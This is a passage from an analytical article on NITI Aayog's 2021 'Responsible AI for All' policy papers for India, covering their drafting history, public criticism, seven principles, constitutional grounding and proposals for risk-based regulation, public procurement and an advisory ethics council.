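# NITI Aayog's Responsible AI for All papers of 2021: principles, oversight proposals and influence

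## How the papers came about, 2018 to 2020

"Responsible AI for All" is the name of two policy papers on artificial intelligence that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published in 2021. Part 1, *Approach Document for India* (NITI Aayog, 2021), appeared in February and contains seven principles for the design and use of AI systems. Part 2, also subtitled *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), followed in August and proposed ways for the government, companies and research institutions to act on the principles. Neither paper has legal force, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring the principles, and a citizen cannot sue on them.

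NITI Aayog advises the government and cannot make binding rules. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) administers the Information Technology Act of 2000 and can issue rules under it. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), in *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll*, described MeitY as the "nodal agency", or lead department, for AI. On 8 February 2018 a committee of the government's top civil servants gave NITI Aayog the job of writing a national AI strategy, according to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018). By that July MeitY had set up four AI committees of its own, and nothing obliged it to adopt NITI Aayog's proposals.

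### The kind of AI the papers cover

NITI Aayog limited its work on responsible AI to narrow AI, meaning AI built for specific tasks. Its 2018 strategy illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play tic-tac-toe. Part 1 excludes artificial general intelligence, which could handle a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence, which would surpass human ability.

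Many narrow systems learn from labelled examples, a method called supervised learning. One example in the 2018 strategy is predicting house prices. People first collect records of past sales. Each record contains inputs, or features, such as the time of year and the interest rate, and the correct answer, or label, which here is the price. The learning algorithm uses a formula with adjustable numbers to predict a price for each past sale, compares the prediction with the label, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the predictions fit the examples well. The developers then test the model on records kept back from training and, if the errors are small enough, apply it to houses with unknown prices.

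No programmer writes the rule that links the inputs to the price. If the model is a simple formula, people can often work out the rule by reading it. But a deep neural network passes the data through many layers of calculation, and even its developers may be unable to explain a given output. This is the "black box" problem that recurs throughout NITI Aayog's papers. A model also picks up the patterns in its examples, so if past decision-makers favoured one group, a model that learns from their decisions will tend to favour the same group.

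### What the 2018 strategy asked for

The slogan "AI for All" comes from the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which the think tank NITI Aayog published on its website on 4 June 2018. The finance minister had called for a national AI programme in that year's budget speech. Despite its title, the document is a discussion paper. Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, introduced it as an "essential pre-read" and said it deliberately left out costs and details of execution because these needed wider consultation first.

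NITI Aayog's 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence makes four kinds of recommendation: more research, worker training and retraining, faster adoption of AI, and guidelines for responsible AI. NITI Aayog also picked five sectors in which it expected AI to do the most for social needs: health, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. It wanted the government to lead in these sectors because private firms might not find the investment worthwhile on their own, and it gave farming as an example.

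Part of the case for responsible AI was that people would not use AI on a large scale unless they trusted it, so the government needed clear mechanisms to protect them. In Part 1, NITI Aayog later described the 2018 aim as a "fine balance" between protecting society and not stifling research and innovation.

In the strategy's chapter on ethics, NITI Aayog called for "much higher standards" of privacy and protection for AI tools, a data protection law, guidelines for particular sectors, and ethics councils at the new research centres it was proposing. Its ideas on liability, however, would each reduce what a developer might owe. It suggested a negligence test, under which a developer pays for harm only if it was careless, rather than strict liability, under which it pays regardless. It also suggested safe harbours for developers who had taken appropriate steps to design, test and monitor their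 product, damages divided according to each party's responsibility, and a bar on lawsuits over harm that was only feared. The chapter discusses fairness, accountability and transparency, which it borrows from the wider debate on AI ethics, but NITI Aayog did not yet have its own list of principles.

### Two drafts

Work on such a list began with a workshop on 13 December 2019. NITI Aayog worked with the World Economic Forum through the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in India. Some details of the early meetings became public only because SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, filed a right-to-information request in August 2020. SFLC.in's *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI* lists the workshop's speakers as Sanjay Sharma of the consultancy Accenture, Amit Sethi of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay and the Supreme Court lawyer Pavan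 Duggal. A second consultation, held online on 21 July 2020, included John Havens of the engineering and standards association IEEE and the American academic Gary Marchant. The only civil society participants were ORF and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a legal think tank.

NITI Aayog prepared a working document, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), for the July meeting and then released it for public comment. The document is a set of slides, with a disclaimer that the content "does not necessarily reflect the views of NITI Aayog". It covers seven kinds of risk from particular AI systems and two kinds of risk to society at large, compares the law in Singapore, the European Union and the United States, and ends with a self-assessment guide for developers.

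They also contain all seven principles, with the same names and in the same order as in the final paper of February 2021. In July, however, NITI Aayog only listed the principles. Tanvi and Prakash noted at the time, in *Summary and Analysis of NITI Aayog's Responsible AI Report*, that it had not explained them further. The public could therefore comment on the seven headings but not on what NITI Aayog meant by them. NITI Aayog added the definitions in Part 1.

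NITI Aayog was much less settled on who should oversee the principles. It wanted an entity that would update them as new uses and problems arose and guide the bodies that set standards and regulations. The entity was to include experts in technology, law and policy, and the sector concerned. NITI Aayog recommended a research institution for the role but did not name one. It also did not explain which ministry the institution would answer to or what would happen if a regulator ignored the institution's guidance.

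The question was still open the following month. The World Economic Forum's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* (2020) said policymakers had to choose between leaving AI to existing regulators, such as those for health and finance, and creating a new statutory authority. They also had to decide how strictly to enforce the principles. The experts NITI Aayog consulted mostly favoured sorting uses of AI by risk and enforcing the principles to different degrees.

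The short consultation period drew complaints. According to SFLC.in, NITI Aayog published the draft on 29 July and asked for comments by 10 August, which gave the public twelve days. SFLC.in asked for more time, citing a government policy that sets 30 days for consultation on laws and policies. That policy may not cover a discussion draft from an advisory body, but NITI Aayog agreed to more time. Its working document gives a deadline of 20 August, and SFLC.in later reported an extension to 28 August.

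Much the same happened with the second draft, NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*. It came out on 18 November 2020 with comments due by 15 December, a deadline also reported in Deccan Herald's *Niti Aayog proposes setting up oversight body for AI*. The comment period was again shorter than 30 days, and SFLC.in objected to this in *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"*. NITI Aayog then extended the deadline to 15 January 2021, which gave people a little over eight weeks in all.

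This second draft replaced the unnamed research institution with an advisory Council for Ethics and Technology and left enforcement to existing regulators. NITI Aayog traced the idea of an oversight body to its 2018 strategy. That reading is generous, because the closest proposals in the strategy's table of government actions are a consortium of ethics councils, whose remit was the conduct of AI research centres, and a centre for studies on the sustainability of technology.

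### The contributors

Rohit Satish and Tanay Mahindru of NITI Aayog helped write Part 1, and Satish and Preeti Syal helped write Part 2. Anna Roy, a NITI Aayog adviser, received the public comments on both drafts and signed the acknowledgements in both papers. The acknowledgements list the World Economic Forum as "knowledge partner". They also mention legal input "enabled by Microsoft" for Part 1 and legal input from Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, an Indian law firm, for Part 2.

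The other contributors to both parts include Google, IEEE, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy and the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which develops AI for social purposes. Several academics also contributed to both, including Sethi, Mayank Vatsa of IIT Jodhpur and Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras. Ravindran's team worked on both papers, according to *Responsible AI policy*, a page from IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI). MeitY, the Reserve Bank of India and the National Health Authority, which runs the public health insurance scheme, gave input on both.

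Companies that sell AI products were thus close to the drafting. In the enforcement draft, which includes proposals on how far companies should regulate themselves, NITI Aayog also thanked a Google team as one of the few outside reviewers. This does not show that Google shaped those proposals, and a government think tank needs the knowledge of people who build AI systems. But the groups that sent the critical comments described below do not appear in the acknowledgements of either final paper.

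### What the critics asked for

The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, posted its response on 14 August 2020 with a short notice, *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document* (2020). The response, *Comments on the Working Document* by Mohandas, Basu and Tandon, praised NITI Aayog for drawing on the Constitution and fundamental rights, where earlier policy papers had only vague references to ethical AI. It then went through the slides in detail.

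Several of their requests match changes in Part 1, one almost word for word. They thought avoiding harm was too modest an aim and wanted AI systems "designed in a manner to enable fundamental rights". The July draft based its principles on "ensuring AI is used beneficially", but Part 1 bases them on ensuring that AI systems are "designed in a manner that enables fundamental rights".

Mohandas and colleagues also objected to the word "user". When the police run facial recognition, the users are the officers, not the people whose faces the system scans. The July draft had asked whether "users" could understand a system's decision. In Part 1, NITI Aayog changed this to "relevant stakeholders" and specified that these include people affected by the decisions. The critics also asked for a definition of AI. Part 1 includes one, but NITI Aayog reused its own 2018 definition instead of the narrower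 one they suggested. NITI Aayog did not credit any of these changes to the Centre, so the influence is an inference from the wording, though it seems a fairly safe inference for the phrase about fundamental rights.

Requests to restrain the use of AI had less influence on the papers. Mohandas and colleagues wanted a moratorium in areas, including policing and the courts, where the potential for harm is high and nobody can yet predict the effects. In Part 2, Satish and Syal instead proposed sandboxes and controlled deployments, which test how risky a system is by trying it under supervision. The critics also worried that Indians would become "guinea pigs" for untested products, given NITI Aayog's ambition to make India an "AI garage" for other developing economies. Part 1 still contains the hope that India will serve as a "test bed". The critics also wanted attention to women and other groups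 who stand to lose most from automation, but Part 1's proposals on jobs mention gig workers and not women.

Mohandas and colleagues also wanted contracts for public-private partnerships to settle who is liable, how often audits take place, and whether the developer must publish its source code if someone challenges the algorithm in court. NITI Aayog partly met this request in Part 2, which recommends mandatory responsible AI practices whenever a public body buys an AI system.

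Their comments also refer to slides on ethics committees and on AI ethics in university courses. The version of the July draft with the 20 August deadline has no such slides, but both subjects appear in the enforcement draft, so NITI Aayog probably moved them there. The commenters had complained that it was unclear where the ethics committees would fit in India's bureaucracy. The enforcement draft gives a model membership and terms of reference for the committees, and places them in the process public bodies use to buy and run AI.

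The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi sent NITI Aayog a response in September 2020. It soon drew on that response in a submission to the telecommunications department, which was planning a common technical framework for AI. In the submission, *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*, Kakkar and Singh argued that the government's own use of AI, for instance to pay benefits or to police, should meet a higher standard because its decisions affect the rights of so many people. They wanted one framework of principles across all sectors, with human oversight in proportion to risk. They also suggested a checklist for bias, a system for sharing information about failures, "model cards" (short documents that record how a model performs under different conditions) and an AI ombudsperson to hear complaints. They added new analysis for this submission,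 so some of these proposals may not have been in the response to NITI Aayog.

The final papers meet some of this. The seven principles apply across sectors, Part 1 has an appendix on ways to make models transparent, and the recommendation on public procurement is a step towards holding the state to a higher standard. The papers do not include the ombudsperson. Part 2's proposed council would advise regulators, carry out research and write model guidelines, but Satish and Syal do not list hearing complaints among its duties in their summary.

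SFLC.in had made the same criticism of the July draft, which it said gave no road map for legislation and no remedy to citizens harmed by an AI system. Part 1 calls for grievance and compensation arrangements, but it has no legal force and cannot oblige anyone to set them up. Internet Freedom Foundation's *Going beyond hashtags* lists four concerns about the enforcement draft: more concrete principles, the extent of the oversight body's role, robust regulation of the private sector, and risk-based restrictions on certain uses of AI. Satish and Syal did tie the strictness of regulation to the likelihood of harm, and they suggested that the government let companies regulate themselves where the risk looks low.

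## Part 1, February 2021: the risks and the seven principles

Part 1 describes nine kinds of risk from narrow AI, relates them to the Indian Constitution, and then states seven principles. As in the July 2020 draft, seven of the risks arise from the design or use of a particular system and affect the people it deals with. NITI Aayog calls these system considerations. The other two, the societal considerations, concern society as a whole. NITI Aayog chose the nine risks after consulting experts, reviewing uses of AI around the world and interviewing agencies that use it in India, but most of its examples of harm come from other countries.

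### Opaque and inconsistent decisions

The list begins with the difficulty of knowing how a system works. The data that developers hold back for testing may not resemble the conditions in which the system is used. NITI Aayog gives the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies reasonably well in tests. Researchers found that it relied on the background of the photograph rather than the animal, so it labelled a husky against the wrong background as a wolf. A good test score therefore does not show that a system is safe to deploy if nobody knows which patterns it uses.

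The next issue is explaining individual decisions. A person who is refused a loan needs the reasons for that refusal, and a general account of the model will not supply them. Without reasons, the person has little to argue with in court, and an auditor cannot easily check whether the lender followed the law. Simple models are easier to explain but usually less accurate than deep neural networks. NITI Aayog also thinks that unexplained output puts off expert users. Many hospitals abandoned IBM's Watson for Oncology. When its recommendations matched doctors' own views, the doctors learned nothing new, and when the recommendations differed, the doctors assumed they were wrong.

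The third risk, which NITI Aayog calls "consistency across stakeholders", is bias, where a system gives different results to people who are alike in every way that matters to the decision. In 2015 Amazon experimented with a hiring tool trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it rated men above women. Software that checked passport photographs for blinking had trouble with people of Asian descent, mostly because its training data had too few Asian faces. Human recruiters are biased too, but one AI system can repeat the same bias across a very large number of decisions.

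The two cases need different remedies. More Asian faces would probably improve the photo checker, but more of Amazon's résumés would only have reflected the company's historical preference for men. Kakkar and Singh had made a similar objection to the 2018 strategy's proposal to find and reduce bias in datasets. They argued that the data are biased because they come from an unequal society, so correcting the dataset is not enough.

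### Wrongful exclusion and the health insurance case

No AI system is right every time, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. If a system that identifies welfare recipients makes an error, someone may lose a benefit that the state guarantees. Officials may also trust the output too much, a tendency known as automation bias. NITI Aayog notes that the typical safeguard is to have a person intervene in such decisions, and it wants people to be able to object to the decisions.

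The paper's main example comes from India's National Health Authority, which runs a public health insurance scheme under which patients receive cashless treatment and the scheme pays the hospital. An AI system flags claims that look fraudulent and the reasons for each flag go to a state anti-fraud unit, which investigates. A flag never stops treatment, but the hospital isn't paid until the queries are resolved.

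An invented example shows why the number of false alarms matters. Suppose hospitals submit 1,000,000 claims, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent. The detector catches 95% of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98% of the genuine ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 9,500 fraudulent claims and 19,800 of the 990,000 genuine ones. It classifies about 98% of all claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate and catch no fraud. Roughly two in three of the detector's 29,300 flags are wrong, because genuine claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

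The authority tried to deal with this in its tender by reserving 8% of the marks for how well a bidder's system could use feedback to reduce false positives and handle errors. It also set a minimum number and value of frauds for the system to find, so the winner could not avoid false alarms by flagging almost nothing. Part of the payment depends on the ratio of true positives to the "total amount of cases", which is ambiguous. If "cases" means flagged claims, the ratio in the invented example is 32%, and the vendor earns more by cutting false alarms. If it means all claims, the ratio is just under 1%, and false alarms do not affect it.

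The scheme protects patients well because a wrong flag delays the hospital's payment, not the patient's operation. But a hospital that is short of cash might start to avoid patients whose claims could be flagged, a possibility NITI Aayog does not discuss. The same safeguard would not work for a system that decides who can join the scheme, since a mistake there would itself exclude the patient.

### Accountability, privacy and security

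Many people shape an AI system, including those who supply the data, build the model and operate it, so it can be hard to decide who should be held responsible for a mistake. NITI Aayog illustrates this "many hands" problem with the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the first recorded death in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The backup driver was looking at a phone. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked on the remaining drivers.

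NITI Aayog's other case involves a Hong Kong investor who let an AI system manage $250 million of his own money, plus borrowed funds. The system lost more than $20 million in one day, and he sued the investment firm for allegedly exaggerating what it could do. NITI Aayog attributes the difficulty of assigning liability partly to opaque models. The Uber case gives this only limited support, because investigators reconstructed the crash in detail, yet dividing the blame between the driver and the company remained hard.

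On privacy, NITI Aayog describes Clearview AI, an American company that collected over 3 billion images from social media to train facial recognition for the police. It also describes two ways a finished model can leak its training data. In model inversion, an attacker uses the model's outputs to reconstruct data such as a person's face. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model was trained on patients with a certain disease, a person's presence in that data can reveal their diagnosis. Elsewhere in Part 1, NITI Aayog presents the 1,100 cameras that monitored crowds at the 2019 Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival, as an example of useful AI, but it does not mention them in its discussion of privacy.

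The last system consideration is security. Attackers can tamper with the training data, copy a model, or make small changes to an input that cause the model to misclassify it. In one experiment, a classifier identified a panda with 57.7% confidence, but after researchers added a little visual noise to the picture, it identified a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A similar attack on a self-driving car could cause an accident.

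### Psychological profiling and jobs

The example of malicious profiling is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal over Facebook data. About 270,000 people installed an app that paid them to take a psychological survey. The app collected data from their profiles and their Facebook friends, covering up to 87 million people, including 562,455 in India. Cambridge Analytica allegedly used the data to build psychological profiles and target political messages, which NITI Aayog calls a violation of the democratic process. The Indian figure is the number of people whose information the app may have taken, and is not evidence that anyone voted differently.

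NITI Aayog says less about jobs. It observes that AI has automated routine work, and proposes closer study of the effects, lifelong training, protection for people in new kinds of work such as gig work, and a long-term economic strategy. In the July 2020 draft, NITI Aayog named manufacturing and IT services as particularly exposed, but it left this out of Part 1.

Mohandas and colleagues found the split between direct and indirect impacts unclear, because the general spread of AI can also have tangible effects on people's lives. They preferred to separate intentional discrimination from unintended discriminatory effects, but NITI Aayog kept its own split. Their distinction would be clearer for cases of bias but would leave no obvious place for job losses or political manipulation.

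### The constitutional argument

Many governments and companies had already published AI principles by 2021. NITI Aayog wanted India's to rest on the country's own accepted values, which it found in constitutional morality. This doctrine holds that the Constitution's values prevail when they conflict with the moral views of the majority, which protects minorities in particular. NITI Aayog cites two cases about the criminal ban on gay sex, Naz Foundation and Navtej Johar, and credits both to the Supreme Court, but the Delhi High Court decided Naz Foundation, in 2009. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment in 2013 and reached the same result as the High Court only in 2018, in Navtej Johar.

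NITI Aayog then lists the relevant articles of the Constitution:

- Article 14 guarantees equality before the law.
- Articles 15 and 16 prohibit discrimination on grounds such as religion, caste and sex, while allowing affirmative action.
- Article 21 protects life and liberty. Courts have held that it also covers privacy and access to healthcare, including health insurance.
- Article 38 directs the state to promote people's welfare and reduce inequality.

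Part 1 adds that the state must account for its actions, and that the Supreme Court has found transparency in decisions to be critical even for private institutions.

NITI Aayog introduces the list as fundamental rights, but Article 38 is a directive principle, a goal for the government that courts cannot enforce. NITI Aayog also places the directive on a living wage under Article 38, when it is in Article 43, which courts cannot enforce either. The lack of enforceability matters most for jobs, since nothing else on the list deals with wages. The principles are also only loosely derived from the articles. Equality and privacy follow readily from them, but the duty to monitor a system throughout its life comes more from good engineering. NITI Aayog also wanted the principles to be compatible with international standards, so the Constitution was probably one source among several.

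### What the principles require

1. Safety and reliability: AI should work as intended, with safeguards for the people it affects and monitoring throughout its life. If it causes unexpected harm, there should be arrangements for complaints, care and compensation.
2. Equality: AI systems must treat people equally if their circumstances are the same in the respects relevant to the decision.
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination: AI should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of their identity, or deepen historic divisions, such as those of religion, caste and sex, in matters such as education and employment. It should strive to avoid unfair exclusion from services and benefits. People who receive an adverse decision should have an affordable and accessible way to challenge it.
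4. Privacy and security: AI should protect the data "used for training the system", and only authorised people should have access.
5. Transparency: Developers should record how a system is designed and how it works, and open it to outside scrutiny and audit "to the extent possible".
6. Accountability: Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system is responsible for their actions. They should assess its direct and indirect impacts, set up internal audits and, if required, external ones, and provide a way to complain.
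7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values: AI should promote such values and "not disturb in any way social harmony in community relationships".

Most of the nine risks have a clear counterpart among the seven principles. Safety and reliability addresses the risk of systems that nobody understands, equality and non-discrimination cover bias and wrongful exclusion, and the principle on human values is the closest match for malicious profiling. Accountability, privacy and security are each named in a principle.

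The principles deal less well with explaining individual decisions. The transparency principle provides for records and audits, but it does not entitle a rejected applicant to reasons. India's later data protection act does not require decisions to be explained either, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

The privacy principle is also narrow. Read literally, it protects people whose data is used to train a system, but not a passer-by whose face the finished system scans. Kakkar and Singh wanted a stricter test for government surveillance, based on the Supreme Court's Puttaswamy judgment on privacy. That test requires a law permitting the intrusion, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim. One of the judges also required safeguards against abuse. NITI Aayog relied on the right to privacy but did not include this test in its principle.

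The non-discrimination principle covers bias in employment, but no principle addresses job losses. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) interprets the principle on human values to mean that AI should create public value and enhance human abilities instead of replacing them. That interpretation would cover job losses, but it goes well beyond NITI Aayog's wording.

The principles also leave out affirmative action, so an admissions system that applied lawful caste quotas might seem to breach the rule against denying a qualified person an opportunity because of their identity. The principles' constitutional basis suggests that NITI Aayog did not intend this, but a developer who read only the principles could not be sure.

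### The self-assessment guide

An appendix turns the principles into questions for anyone who builds, buys or runs an AI system, and groups the questions by stage of the system's life.

The first stage, in which an organisation defines the problem, is the most demanding. The organisation should set up an ethics committee that includes social scientists and sector experts to assess how much harm the system could do. It should also create a complaints process, ideally free to use, and decide how much explanation people will need. The procurement document should state the vendor's responsibilities and the fairness goals, which should cover the social cost of wrongly including or excluding someone. The terms of use should allow outside researchers to audit the system.

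When collecting data, developers should check which laws apply, use only the data they need, mask personal details and test whether the data represent the people the system will serve. They should recruit people from varied backgrounds to label the data and measure how much these labellers disagree. When choosing a model, developers should pick an explainable one if it is accurate enough. If not, they should document another way to explain the model's decisions. During training, they should make sure the model does not memorise personal data.

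Evaluation includes calculating error rates for each group in the population, which could have exposed the fault in the passport photo checker. It also includes adversarial testing by a diverse group of users. The ethics committee reviews the results before deployment. Afterwards, the organisation keeps tracking performance and fairness, and lets third parties examine the system.

The guide is more concrete than the principles and covers the explanation of individual decisions, which the principles omit. But it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. Organisations must judge the "degree of harm" without a common scale. ORF criticised NITI Aayog for this omission and contrasted its approach with the European Union's named levels of risk.

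### Whether fundamental rights bind private companies

Indian courts had traditionally enforced most fundamental rights only against the state. A government department that used a biased system could therefore face a constitutional challenge, while a private company usually could not. Mohandas and colleagues complained that the July 2020 draft did not address private-sector accountability. They argued that constitutional duties should still apply when a company carries out a public function for the state. This argument would cover a contractor running a welfare system, but not a company hiring its own staff.

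The law has since moved towards NITI Aayog's position. In January 2023 the Supreme Court ruled four to one that people can enforce Articles 19 and 21 against private parties (Das 2023, *Article 19 & 21 Rights Can Be Enforced Against Private Individuals*). Article 19 protects free speech, among other freedoms, and Article 21 is the basis of the right to privacy. A summary by the law firm AMLEGALS lists other provisions that apply to private parties, including the part of Article 15 on access to places such as shops, but not Article 14, the general guarantee of equality, or Article 16, which concerns public employment. So a company like Clearview might now face a constitutional claim in India, but a rejected job applicant would struggle to bring one against a private employer that used a tool like Amazon's.

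The best reply is that NITI Aayog used the Constitution as a source of shared values and did not claim that every article already binds every developer. Parliament or a regulator could turn those values into duties for companies. This is a fair defence of the principles as a guide for lawmakers. But it also means the constitutional basis does little to prevent discrimination by private companies, one of Part 1's best examples, until someone passes a law.

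### Social harmony and the protection of minorities

NITI Aayog chose constitutional morality, a doctrine that protects minorities from majority opinion, but in its principle on human values it also told developers not to disturb social harmony "in any way". These can conflict if, for example, a matchmaking service uses AI to suggest partners across caste lines and local groups protest. The suggestions disturb harmony in the community, but under constitutional morality the couple's freedom should come first. A cautious company could cite the principle on human values as a reason to remove the feature.

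The July 2020 draft supports a kinder reading. It linked social disharmony to propaganda and cited Myanmar, where online hate speech and fake news targeted one community and led to ethnic violence. In that case, protecting harmony means protecting a minority. NITI Aayog also based all seven principles on enabling fundamental rights, so rights should presumably prevail if they conflict with harmony. NITI Aayog probably intended this reading, but the Myanmar example does not appear in Part 1, and a ban on inciting hatred would have expressed the idea with much less risk of misuse.

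Constitutional morality is now in dispute. A nine-judge bench of the Supreme Court is considering its place in cases on religious freedom, in proceedings that grew out of a ban on women aged 10 to 50 at the Sabarimala temple. In April 2026 the government's Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, asked the Court to abandon the doctrine as a basis for judicial review because it was vague and subjective, according to Verdictum (2026). Supreme Court Observer reported that Shivam Singh, a lawyer assisting the Court, argued that judges can use the doctrine to help interpret the Constitution but cannot strike down a law on that basis alone. In late November one of the judges said the verdict was likely by 18 December (Mohanty 2026, *Sabarimala case*).

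Singh's position would leave NITI Aayog's argument largely intact, because NITI Aayog uses the doctrine to interpret values, not to invalidate laws. Rejecting the doctrine completely would still leave Articles 14, 15, 16 and 21 in place, but it would remove the reason NITI Aayog gave for looking beyond the text of the Constitution. The principles with the weakest link to a specific article would lose the most support.

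### The exclusion of general AI

Covering only narrow AI made the work manageable and suited the systems NITI Aayog had studied. A fraud detector has one task, so its developer can define an error, measure it for different groups and identify the people affected. The principles depend on having such a defined task, because AI can work "as intended" only if someone has decided what it is for. The self-assessment guide also starts by defining a problem.

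This scheme is a poor fit for a general-purpose model, such as one that writes text and computer code on request. Its developer cannot list every use in advance, and a business that later applies it to loans or medical advice may know little about how it was trained. The principles make both responsible for their actions but do not specify what the developer must tell the business. Part 1 also does not discuss systems that might escape human control, a concern usually associated with more general AI.

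In NITI Aayog's defence, the AI that could harm people in India in 2021 was mostly narrow, and a paper about superintelligence would have done little for a patient with a disputed insurance claim. Many of the principles still work when a business uses a general model for a specific decision, because the business can test for bias, keep records and hear complaints. It is harder to decide what to require of the model's developer before anyone has chosen a use for the model. NITI Aayog expected technology to outgrow its list of principles and called for regular updates, but it left how to make them to Part 2.

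## Part 2, August 2021: regulation, procurement and an advisory council

Part 2 proposes ways to get people to follow the seven principles. NITI Aayog gave most of the work to the government, which makes policy, regulates industries and buys AI systems. The paper's main recommendations are to regulate AI according to risk, attach conditions to public purchases, and create an advisory Council for Ethics and Technology (CET). The enforcement draft of November 2020 already contained versions of these ideas, and in places it was more specific about who should check AI systems and how.

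### How strict the rules would be

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause more harm. NITI Aayog took this principle almost word for word from Germany's Data Ethics Commission. It rejected uniform rules because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The enforcement draft gives the example of face recognition, which can unlock a phone or support surveillance.

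Where the risk is low, companies would regulate themselves and the government would try to keep the regulatory burden small. NITI Aayog thought this might work only if companies also had ways to account for their decisions, explain their systems and handle complaints.

Where the risk is unclear, the developer would either test the system in a policy sandbox, under supervision and often with some rules relaxed, or release it on a limited scale in a controlled deployment. Officials would use what they observed to develop rules. The National Digital Health Mission, a government health technology programme, already had a sandbox of this kind.

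NITI Aayog proposes the strictest treatment for systems that could violate fundamental rights or are highly likely to cause harm. For these systems, it says the government "should consider increased scrutiny and mandate responsible AI practices". It describes the European Union's 2021 proposal to ban a few uses of AI but proposes no bans for India, although the Internet Freedom Foundation had asked for restrictions on certain uses.

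A risk assessment should cover a system's software, the people who run it, and both its direct and indirect effects. For the health insurance fraud detector in Part 1, that would mean looking at how long the anti-fraud unit's queries delay payments to hospitals.

Sectoral regulators would stay in charge of AI in their own fields "for the time being". NITI Aayog argued that this would avoid conflicting guidelines and extra paperwork. Some regulators had already started overseeing AI. In 2019 the securities regulator, SEBI, told mutual funds to report the AI systems they offered or used.

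Existing law also partly fills a gap in the transparency principle, which does not entitle people to reasons for a decision. Indian judges, administrative authorities and tribunals must give reasons for their findings. NITI Aayog concluded that any AI system that took over such decisions would probably have to be explainable. That would help someone whose case was decided by an automated tribunal, but not someone refused a loan by a private lender.

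New laws might follow as high-risk uses matured. NITI Aayog's example is the law of evidence, which it thought did not treat the output of predictive policing algorithms as electronic evidence. The passage deals only with the output's status as evidence and leaves open whether the police should use such algorithms. ORF interpreted it more broadly, as a proposal to legislate on predictive policing because the practice threatens fundamental rights.

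### The missing test for high risk

The scheme depends on sorting uses of AI by risk, but Part 2 has no test for doing so. NITI Aayog left the CET to identify high-risk uses in consultation with sectoral authorities. The lack of a common risk scale matters more here than in Part 1's voluntary guide, and ORF called the proposal incomplete without clear benchmarks.

NITI Aayog had better options available. Its enforcement draft defined high-risk uses as those that could cause "significant harm to individuals" and asked the public to suggest a framework for identifying them. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's IT industry, recommended the German commission's system, which has five levels of risk. The final paper describes the German, European and Australian approaches in an appendix but adopts none of them. Industry resistance does not explain the omission, since NASSCOM represents the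 companies that the rules would bind.

NITI Aayog was also unclear about what it meant by risk. The paper's introduction bases the strictness of regulation on the "likelihood of harm", while its chapter on regulation refers to the "potential for harm". These two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose a music app makes poor recommendations to 30% of its users, and a system that sets drug doses makes a fatal error for one patient in 100,000. The music app is far more likely to do some harm, but the harm done by the dosing system is far more severe. A regulator needs to consider both likelihood and severity, as Australia's framework does.

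A company that considers its own product low-risk would regulate itself, and Part 2 does not provide for anyone to check that judgement. Sandboxes do not solve this, because a product enters a sandbox only after someone has decided that its risk is unclear.

Part 2 also has no procedure for bringing systems already in use into line with the principles. ORF pointed out that Delhi and Tamil Nadu had adopted facial recognition to take attendance in schools, despite the privacy risks and the technology's trouble identifying children accurately.

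### Research, data and training

Beyond regulation, NITI Aayog wanted the government to support research on how AI affects marginalised communities, and on subjects such as liability, gig work and universal basic income, because private funding might not be enough. India could then bring its own findings to international debates, which NITI Aayog thought were dominated by Western concerns. It also wanted better language tools, citing a Google report that 90% of India's internet users prefer to search in local languages.

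A developer cannot easily test a model for bias against a group that barely appears in the data. The government collects data on people from every part of society but publishes mostly summary statistics, which are of little use for training a model. NITI Aayog suggested that the government find ways to release more detailed data while protecting privacy.

Courses for all branches of the civil service could include training on AI, with different content for different roles. Senior officials would learn how machine learning works and how to buy it well. Staff who use a system would learn its limits so that they know when to step in, and the people it affects would learn their rights and how to complain.

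### Procurement and the ethics committees

The government has more direct power when it is the customer. NITI Aayog recommended making responsible AI practices mandatory in public procurement, which would create demand for them among the companies that help build most government AI systems. BSA (2021), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, had asked it to limit procurement guidelines to high-risk uses, but NITI Aayog kept the wider scope.

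Part 2 also called for specific indicators of whether a system is trustworthy, and for model procurement documents that settle who is liable if someone uses the AI in violation of the principles. But NITI Aayog warned that public procurement already suffered from poor monitoring and limited accountability, and that more layers of regulation could make it worse.

This worry may explain the largest cut from the enforcement draft, NITI Aayog's proposal for an ethics committee to oversee the purchase, development and operation of public AI systems. The committee would weigh a system's possible harms and benefits, examine the plan for reducing the risks, and recommend whether to approve it. It would decide how much review the system needed, including any external audit, and ensure people had an affordable way to challenge the system's decisions. It would also ensure that the organisation protected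 whistleblowers, and document every review.

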